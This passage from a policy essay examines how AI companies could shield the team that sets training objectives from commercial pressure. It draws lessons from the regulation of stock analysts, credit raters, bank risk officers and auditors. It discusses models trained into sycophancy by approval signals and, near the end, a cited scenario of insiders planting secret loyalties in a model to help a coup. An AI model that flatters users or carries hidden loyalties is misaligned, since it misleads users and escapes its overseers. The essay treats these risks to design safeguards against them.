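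The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because the 12 firms had also paid large penalties, hired independent monitors and learned that regulators were watching them. Corwin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher expected cost of publishing biased research. *Changes in Analysts' Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage* supports this explanation. It finds that analysts become less optimistic after a regulator acts against their own firm, and also after it acts against a competitor, which doesn't change their own reporting lines. This is compatible with the bias that Corwin and colleagues found at the other banks, because analysts can become less optimistic in general and still favour clients.

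Still, the study suggests that the weaker rules were not enough. The other banks also had to stop bankers from supervising analysts and stop paying analysts for particular deals, yet their analysts kept favouring clients.

### Other ways to influence an analyst

The settlement barred firms from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue but allowed them to base it on the results of the whole firm. Several people told GAO that analysts therefore still knew a negative rating could cost them money.

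An information barrier also failed at one settlement firm, where, according to GAO, the system for blocking electronic messages between analysts and bankers did not work for nearly nine months. GAO still concluded that the 12 firms had generally complied, and most of the investors, brokers and others it interviewed thought the reforms had reduced bankers' influence.

Analysts faced pressure to generate trading commissions as well as banking fees. *Broker Trading Volume* finds that brokers are less likely to demote analysts whose forecasts generate more trading. Analysts who had drawn a lot of trading with optimistic forecasts became more optimistic the following year. Similarly, an AI company could shield the team that sets its training objectives from pressure to raise advertising revenue but leave it under pressure to raise subscription revenue.

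Analysts also think about their next job. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and so might want to work for a company they judge. For potential employers, their first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast is easier for a bank to beat. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. This fits Tirole's point that people whose pay doesn't depend on results act with their careers in mind.

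Some of the conflict may have shifted to "top picks", a label analysts began giving their favourite shares after the settlement. *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* finds that companies with this label are more likely to be banking clients than those with ordinary buy recommendations, although top picks also have greater investment value. Institutions distinguish good top picks from bad ones, but individual investors don't.

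Even the safeguards changed what analysts wrote. Firms had to set up committees to review large changes to an analyst's target price for a share. A former senior analyst told Piorkowski (2024) that they sometimes reconsidered a revision to keep it below the review threshold, "because it would slow me down". If an AI company reviewed only large changes to reward weights, its engineers would have the same reason to make several small ones.

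### Did investors get better research?

Analysts became less biased after the reforms, but their research did not clearly become more useful. GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms. Five of the six that looked at optimism found fewer positive recommendations, more negative ones, or both. But only one of three found that following the recommendations became more profitable, and only one of four found that investors reacted to them more strongly. Two studies of earnings forecasts differed on whether accuracy improved. Staff at an institutional money manager told GAO that research had become more independent but not necessarily better.

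Separation may also have reduced the amount of research. Suppose it costs a bank $100,000 a year to cover a small company, and the coverage brings in $40,000 of trading commissions. If the coverage also gives the bank a 10% chance of a deal worth $1 million, it adds $100,000 of expected banking revenue and is profitable. The settlement forbade firms to count expected banking revenue when they chose which companies to cover, so the same coverage would lose $60,000 a year based on the revenue the bank could count.

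In a statement published by Markets Media, Mark Uyeda, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said it was "not a coincidence" that banks had produced much less research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. The settlement could plausibly have contributed, but it may be only one of several causes. In *Time to Move On*, Cook, who runs the industry's main self-regulator, FINRA, also describes shrinking coverage, particularly of smaller companies, but attributes it to a variety of factors.

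The settlement has ended. In 2010 a court removed many of its terms, mostly because industry rules covered the same matters, but refused to let analysts and bankers discuss market trends without a chaperone. According to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the commission consented on 5 December 2025 to ending the remaining terms, and the court later approved.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that this could make analysts corrupt again. Cook replies that the industry's current rule, in force since 2015, covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement and requires barriers between analysts and bankers. He adds that in 2014 analysts at several settlement firms improperly sought business on a proposed share offering, despite the settlement's stricter terms. FINRA wrote the current rule, so Cook is defending his own organisation's work. Corwin and colleagues'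 results are some reason to be cautious about relying on industry-wide rules, though their data end before the current rule took effect.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. An agency that rates strictly may lose customers to a more generous competitor.

SEC Rule 17g-5 prohibits a credit rating agency from issuing a rating if anyone who helps determine it also takes part in sales or marketing, or is influenced by sales considerations. The ban also covers people who develop or approve the agency's rating methods. This is a close legal parallel to keeping revenue units away from reward weights, because a rating method affects many bonds at once, just as a reward weight affects many answers.

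In 2013, before the rule took its present form, SEC examiners found that four smaller credit rating agencies had failed to separate their analytical and business staff (Carrier Management, 2013). They also found that six agencies had not followed their own rating methods.

A later case shows that sales staff can pressure analysts despite an existing separation between them. In July 2017, a customer hired S&P, one of the largest credit rating agencies, to rate a security backed by large mortgages. S&P's analysts gave the customer preliminary feedback that contained a calculation error. Over five days in August, sales staff repeatedly pressed the analysts to give a rating consistent with that feedback, according to Structured Credit Investor's *Conflict of interest charge settled* (2022).

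*S&P Global fined $2.5M over conflict of interest lapses* (Appel, 2022) reports that S&P already required messages between the two departments to go through its compliance staff, a practice called chaperoning. The SEC concluded that the sales staff had nevertheless become "participants in the rating process" because of the content, urgency, number and timing of their messages. Chief Investment Officer's *S&P Global Settles SEC Conflict of Interest Charges* quotes that phrase and adds that S&P itself reported the episode to the regulator.

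The sales staff may have thought they were being fair to a customer who had relied on S&P's earlier feedback. An AI product manager who messages researchers every few hours before a launch could be equally sincere, and could influence the decision just as much without having a formal say in it.

Separation can also fail at the top of a company. In June 2022 the SEC charged Egan-Jones, a smaller rating agency, and its founder and chief executive, Sean Egan. The commission found that in 2019 Egan had taken part in both marketing to a client and determining its rating. He headed the ratings group at the time, so a barrier between departments would not have separated his marketing work from his rating work.

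These cases show that regulators can enforce the rule, but not how often sales pressure succeeds unnoticed. US law helps by requiring the SEC to examine the agencies every year and publish a summary of its findings. The SEC collects these summaries on its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page. The teams that set training objectives at AI companies face no comparable inspection.

The rule also doesn't change who pays for ratings. Rating analysts know that the borrower is paying, even if they never speak to a salesperson. There is little sign that ratings became more accurate after Congress tightened the law in 2010. Markets may discipline the agencies more effectively, because investors who trade a borrower's debt set prices that can expose a mistaken rating.

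### Bank risk officers

A bank's risk officers judge whether its traders and lenders are taking too much risk. The first version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) examined the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, and built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index measures risk managers' standing in the company as much as their separation from the business. For example, it includes whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive and how that officer's pay compares with the chief executive's.

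Companies that scored high in 2006 went into the financial crisis holding fewer of the mortgage securities that later caused large losses. The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in 2013, reports that companies with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a higher return on assets and a lower risk of extreme losses the next year.

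Strong risk officers may have restrained their banks, or cautious banks may have been more likely to appoint strong risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out the second explanation by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution between banks. According to the 2010 abstract, the result also held when they accounted for the effect of past risk on later controls. Neither method fully accounts for a board that becomes more cautious and, in the same year, promotes its risk officer and tells its traders to cut back. The study is therefore good evidence that banks with powerful risk officers are safer, and moderate evidence that the risk officers make them safer.

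Creating a new body is not enough by itself. At banks, what a board does with its risk committee probably matters more than whether it has one. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, found that banks did not become less risky on average after their boards set up risk committees. They argue that a committee can still be valuable, since a bank may want to understand its risks without reducing them. By contrast, *Risk governance* looks at what US bank boards did after regulators demanded higher standards, and finds better performance at banks that adopted practices for deciding how much risk to accept.

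### Auditors

Auditors check a company's accounts for its shareholders, but the largest audit firms also sell consulting and tax advice, often for more money. If an audit partner upsets a company's managers, colleagues may lose a future contract. In 2020 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to separate their audit practices from the rest of their businesses by mid-2024. The separation was functional, meaning the audit practices stayed in the same firms.

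Each firm had to give its audit practice a board with a majority of independent members, base audit partners' pay above all on the quality of their audits, and publish separate accounts for the practice. The regulator did not want other departments to persistently subsidise auditing, or audit partners to keep taking more in profits than their practice earned.

The rule on subsidies reflects the fact that a department is less independent when other departments fund it, as they would fund an objective-setting team. But the reform does not change the pressure from the audited company, which still pays the auditor. Because the four largest firms made the change on the same timetable, researchers cannot compare them with a similar firm that stayed integrated.

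### Pay, reporting lines, information and ownership

None of the four arrangements required different owners, so they provide no test of structural separation. They differ more in the other respects.

| | Analysts under the settlement | Credit raters | Risk officers at high-scoring banks | UK auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No link to banking revenue, but a possible link to the whole firm's results | Depends on the agency | High relative to the chief executive's | Based above all on audit quality |
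| Reporting line | Separate from bankers | No part in sales | Senior enough to challenge other executives | A board with an independent majority |
| Information | Chaperoned contact with bankers | Protected from sales considerations | Need to see the business's risks | Can still consult the firm's other specialists |
| Source of money | The whole bank | Mostly the borrowers they rate | The whole bank | Mostly the companies they audit |

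Changing who employees report to seems necessary but not enough. Analysts at the banks outside the settlement stayed biased even though they no longer answered to bankers. Determined colleagues got around information barriers at S&P, so such barriers are useful mainly because they create a rule that someone can be caught breaking. Pay rules help less when employees still share in the whole company's profits or hope to work for the people they judge.

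The 12 settlement firms had all three protections as well as penalties, so we can't tell from their improvement which of these mattered most. But they are the only group here with a large, measured fall in bias, and their analysts had reason to believe that breaking the rules would be expensive. A company that voluntarily separates its objective-setting team could copy the offices, pay rules and chaperones fairly easily, but would find it harder to create a believable penalty for its own executives.

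The example of bank risk officers gives some support to integration. They need to know in detail what traders and lenders are doing, so a strict information barrier would make them less effective. The officers at the safer banks had that knowledge and enough seniority to use it. A team that sets training objectives could likewise work closely with product staff and see all their user data, provided it had the rank to refuse their requests.

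## What would a working separation need inside an AI company?

To let its objective-setting team refuse requests from product staff, an AI company would have to divide several powers and protect the people who hold them. Failures in other industries suggest most of the parts of such a design.

### Five powers to divide

| Power | Who would hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a reward signal | Anyone in the company | Product staff know things about users that researchers don't |
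| Setting its weight | The objective-setting team | The weight determines how far approval can outrun accuracy |
| Choosing launch metrics | A separate evaluation group | People who train a model shouldn't also mark it |
| Vetoing a release | The head of evaluation | Objectors to GPT-4o's April update had no power to stop it |
| Overruling a veto | The chief executive, with written reasons | Someone has to be able to end a deadlock |

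Whoever controls the weights in the training objective also has to control everything that has a similar effect: the range of each score, the guidelines for raters, the mix of users whose clicks enter training, and the system prompt. Otherwise product staff could still use these to get the model they wanted.

The evaluation group should choose its metrics before anyone sees results, because someone can usually find a measure on which a popular model does well. It should also keep some tests hidden from the trainers, who might otherwise unintentionally train the model to pass them.

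A veto that applies only when a model breaks a measured limit would not have stopped HH, the sycophantic candidate that felt wrong to OpenAI's testers but broke no such limit. The head of evaluation could also have a weaker power to delay a release for five days when experienced testers are uneasy. If no one found a way to measure the problem in that time, the release would go ahead.

The last power, overruling a veto, is the hardest to assign. Independent directors have less at stake in this quarter's growth than the chief executive, but they work part-time and would struggle to judge a reward weight in a day or two. The chief executive is the more practical choice, provided that she cannot overrule a veto too easily. The company could require her to sign written reasons, send them to the independent directors before launch and publish a summary within three months.

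### Six protections

A working separation would first need to address pay, because Google's search engineers worked apart from the advertising team but still owned Google shares. Nobody who sets the weights in training objectives or runs evaluations should earn a bonus or promotion for usage. Shares are harder to deal with, because a laboratory that paid only in cash would lose recruits to rivals that offered stock. A researcher with $2 million of stock gains $20,000 if an update raises the company's value by 1%. Few single updates move a company's value that much, so shares probably create less pressure than a usage bonus, but they still create some.

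The team that sets training objectives also needs a budget that product executives can't cut, covering computing power as well as salaries. If the team couldn't train its own comparison models, it would have to rely on the product team's account of what a training signal does, much as Openreach depended on BT's researchers.

Independent directors should appoint and dismiss the heads of both groups. They should also have to approve any reorganisation that moves or dissolves either group, because Facebook ended its Civic Integrity team without needing to fire its leader.

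The team should have complete access to user data. It would see complaints, ratings and A/B tests, and could run its own tests. The company would withhold only revenue forecasts, which contain no information about whether an answer was good.

A written log would record each change to a signal, weight, scale, rating guideline or system prompt, along with the evidence, who asked for the change and who decided on it. Some stock analysts kept their revisions small to avoid a committee's review, so the company should hold a review whenever the total logged change since the last review passes a limit.

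Finally, someone outside the company has to check that the log is accurate. An auditor hired by the independent directors could compare it with the training code, rerun a sample of the tests and publish a summary. US regulators do roughly this in their regular inspections of credit rating agencies.

### A user-approval signal goes through the system

Suppose a product team proposes adding thumbs-up clicks to a chatbot's reward (all figures here are invented). The team expects the share of users who return the next day to rise from 40% to 41%, which would mean ten million more people a day for a service with a billion users. The objective-setting team trains four small versions and tests them.

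| Approval's share of the reward | Users who return next day | At-fault users whom the model endorses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0% | 34% |
| 10% | 40.6% | 35% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 39% |
| 30% | 41.2% | 46% |

Raising the signal's weight from zero to 10% brings more than half of the promised gain and adds one point of sycophancy. Raising it from 10% to 20% brings a smaller gain and adds four more points. The team therefore accepts the signal at a weight of 10%.

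This choice depends on a test precise enough to tell 34% from 35%. With 1,000 test conversations per version, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.34 × 0.66/1000 + 0.35 × 0.65/1000) = 0.021

or 2.1 percentage points, so the apparent one-point rise could easily be chance. Cutting the error to half a point takes about 18,000 conversations per version, or fewer if both versions answer the same prompts. Measuring the return rate to within a tenth of a point takes about 480,000 users per version, which sounds worse but is trivial for a company with a billion of them. Someone has to write and grade the sycophancy test, while the return rate arrives free with the product. Unless the budget pays for a large test, the team will be arguing from a vague number against a precise one.

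The evaluation group set two limits on sycophancy scores before the work began. A new model may not score more than two points above the current one, or more than three points above a fixed reference version. The second limit is meant to catch slow drift. If each release after the reference version were one point more sycophantic than the last, every release would stay within the first limit, but the fourth would exceed the second limit.

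The finished candidate includes several other changes, one of which also made it more agreeable. It scores 37.5%, 3.5 points above the current model, and the head of evaluation vetoes it. The product team can either appeal or accept two weeks of retraining with a smaller weight on approval.

| Party | Sees | Decides | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Complaints, usage and revenue forecasts | Whether to propose the signal and whether to appeal | The request and the promised gain |
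| Objective-setting team | All user data and its own trial runs, but no revenue forecasts | Whether to use the clicks and at what weight | Every weight it tried and why it chose one |
| Evaluation group | The candidate, the hidden tests and the A/B results | The limits, and any hold or veto | The limits in advance, then scores and dissent |
| Chief executive | Both sides' cases, including revenue | Whether to overrule | Signed reasons |
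| Independent directors | The log and every overruling | Budgets, appointments and dismissals | Minutes and a yearly public summary |
| Outside auditor | The log, the code and the tests | Whether the log is accurate | A report with a public summary |

Commercial pressure could still affect training before the proposal reaches anyone. Product staff design the app, so they decide when it prompts people for a rating. If the prompt appears mostly after emotional conversations, more of the clicks will come from people who wanted reassurance, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model would become more sycophantic, even if nobody changed a weight. The objective-setting team would need control over which clicks it samples, and the log would have to record changes to the rating button.

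Commercial pressure can also reach the team through deadlines. A veto is far more disruptive once a company has announced a launch date, so the company should announce one only after evaluation. Product staff can also keep messaging researchers, as S&P's sales staff did with its analysts, and most of those messages will look reasonable individually. Like Openreach in its first decade, the team would have no say over the largest choices, such as which products to build.

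The chief executive could overrule every veto. Publishing these decisions would make the pattern visible, and directors who disliked it could act. But at a company like Meta, where one person holds most of the shareholder votes, they could do little more than resign.

### Veto only, separate team or separate company

A company need not adopt all of this at once.

| | Veto only | Separate team | Separate legal entity |
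|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Independent evaluators can stop a finished model | An insulated team also sets signals and weights | A subsidiary with its own directors does both jobs under contract |
| What it can prevent | The release of a bad candidate | Training on a bad reward | The same, with more protection against reorganisation |
| Cost in speed | Days for review, weeks after a refusal | Trials before each change to the reward | Trials, plus negotiation over scope and price |
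| Cost in knowledge | Small, since trainers still work with product staff | Moderate, since product staff may share less | Large, since staff and systems are apart |

A separate team's early trials add delay, but they can also reduce the delay caused by a veto. Suppose evaluation takes three days, one candidate in ten fails, and retraining takes 21 days. A veto then delays the average release by 3 + 0.1 × 21, or 5.1 days. If the team's trials cut failures to one in thirty, they would save 1.4 days per release, so they would speed up releases only if they delayed them by less than that. OpenAI's argument for putting safety staff inside research depends on a similar saving, and a laboratory could check it by counting how many candidates fail and how long each repair takes.

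A subsidiary would be the hardest form of separation to run, because it would depend on the parent's models and computing power and have only one customer. It would be more durable than the other forms, but ring-fenced banks stay separate because a law requires it and a supervisor enforces it. Without either, the parent could rewrite its contract with the subsidiary whenever the terms became inconvenient.

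### What existing rules require

Four recent instruments already require some kind of independent check, and two of them are law.

| Instrument | Force | Independent role | Effect on objective-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Law | Compliance function | Monitors the risks that objectives create |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | An executive who monitors risk | Regulators receive the specification, not the weights |
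| California's SB 53 | Law | Left to each company | None, outside catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal team, auditor and board committee | Depends on how companies define their controls |

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms and search engines to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources to do its job. The head of that function reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without its approval. This is close to the protection a team that sets training objectives would need, though the article does not require the management body to consist of outsiders.

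This rule will soon apply to ChatGPT. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which means OpenAI must meet extra duties by January 2027. These include assessing and reducing risks such as those to users' mental well-being. A compliance officer could therefore warn the board that a reward signal was teaching ChatGPT to flatter people in distress, but Article 41 gives that officer no power to change the signal or stop a launch.

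It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI must also account for its advertising system, and approved researchers will be able to request data on whether its safeguards work. These requests could give outsiders their first legal route to evidence about the effects of ChatGPT's training objective.

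The EU's code of practice covers a company's internal organisation in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to give the EU's AI Office each model's system prompt and a specification of how the model should behave, including how it ranks competing principles. They also agree to record key decisions about risk and to provide risk teams with staff, money, information and computing power.

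Under the code's standard allocation of responsibility, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The heads of research and product own the risk and manage it day to day. This arrangement therefore leaves training objectives with the people who build and ship the model. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice president would fit poorly with it if she were also the executive who monitors risk, though a company may meet the code in other ways. These duties cover only systemic risks, which may not include everyday flattery.

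The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is narrower. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including their "internal governance practices". A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, through a weapon, a crime the model commits without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. This definition would not cover a chatbot that slowly made millions of people more sure of themselves. The law's whistleblower rules protect staff who handle critical safety incidents, so they would usually not protect a researcher who objected to a reward weight.

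SB 53's provisions on published frameworks could still be useful. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and one that materially changes it must publish a justification within 30 days. If a company put its rules on reward changes in the framework, they would be harder to abandon quietly, though a rule aimed only at flattery might fall outside the framework's legal scope.

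The White House Accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, has the broadest set of parts. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers that each company commits to: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of directors. The listed concerns are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

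The companies have since agreed to have an internal team, an auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

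A company could probably comply with all four instruments while its growth team set every reward weight. But the signatories of the Accord are about to hire auditors, write standards and assign directors a role, and they are free to include reward changes in that work. Adding a log of reward weights to an auditor's contract would be much cheaper than creating a new body to inspect the log later.

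### Who would hold the objective-setters to account?

One danger of insulation is that a few dozen researchers would decide how a chatbot treats a billion people, and nobody responsible for customers could stop them. Product managers lose users when they make mistakes, but a protected team with its own budget could impose its tastes or politics for years and dismiss every complaint as commercial pressure.

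The danger is larger if AI systems become more powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could allow a very small group to seize power, because AI systems could do the work of the many people whose cooperation a coup would otherwise need. In one of their scenarios, someone with access to training gives a model secret loyalties, so that it serves particular people while appearing to serve everybody. They worry about company leaders as well as governments. An insulated team that worked in secret would have the access needed to create such loyalties.

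Their concern also applies to integrated companies, where a chief executive already controls both the researchers and the product. Separation moves some of that power and need not increase it. The important question is whether anyone else can see how the people who hold that power use it. The proposed remedies are mostly ways to make this visible: published rules for model behaviour, audits for hidden loyalties, and oversight by more than one group.

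Publishing the specification helps outsiders spot a model that departs from it, but the training objective can favour one principle over another without contradicting the text. The team should also publish how it settles recurring conflicts, such as how large a rise in sycophancy scores it will accept to make a model more popular. It could do this without revealing the objective's formula.

Public input can make the specification more legitimate. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. People can sensibly vote on whether a chatbot should contradict a user who is wrong, but few could say whether approval should make up 5% or 10% of the reward. People who like agreeable answers may also vote for them.

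Dividing authority does more to stop a researcher from slipping in a private aim. In the design above, the objective-setting team sets weights but doesn't approve the specification, choose the tests or hire its own head. The researcher would have to get the aim past an evaluation group with hidden tests and an auditor who reads the code. A users' trust of the kind Hitzig proposed could add another check by controlling which clicks enter training. But each check also adds someone who can delay an improvement, so a company could end up with a model that nobody has the authority to fix.

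The accountability objection is very strong against a team that writes its own goals. It is weaker against a team that works to a published specification, because other people can then point out where it has failed. Customers are not much of a substitute for that scrutiny, since they can punish only the faults they notice.

### Better metrics and liability

Better measurement is the easiest alternative to separation. Google's search team switched from counting searches to counting users' needs without having to move any engineers. Even a company with no independent team could penalise sycophancy when it chooses among candidate models.

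A manager who wants growth can shrink the penalty for one fault or put off building a test for the next. It is still better to build metrics first, and separation becomes worthwhile when managers have good tests and keep ignoring the results. A company with no sycophancy test can't yet know whether its managers would act on the results.

Legal liability can restrain a chief executive who could overrule an internal veto, because she can't overrule a court. The prospect of damages also gives her a reason to want the veto, and liability leaves each company free to choose its own organisation. Its weakness is that many harms are too small for anyone to sue over. Suppose a model's habit of flattering users earns a company $50 million a year but leads 100 million users into bad decisions that cost them an average of 80 cents each. A company that had to pay for the full $80 million of harm would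 drop the habit. If courts made it pay for only a fifth, it would owe $16 million and still come out $34 million ahead.

Lawsuits are better suited to grave injuries, such as the deaths that families blame on GPT-4o, though proving that a chatbot caused an injury is difficult and takes years. Fear of lawsuits could also lead a company to train its model to refuse to discuss anything painful.

Liability can also undermine the log. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for a written record that a team chose 10% over 5%, knowing that sycophancy would rise, and a cautious legal department would tell staff to stop writing such things down. Lawmakers who want both liability and the log would have to make the log compulsory, or let a company that kept an honest one use it in its defence.
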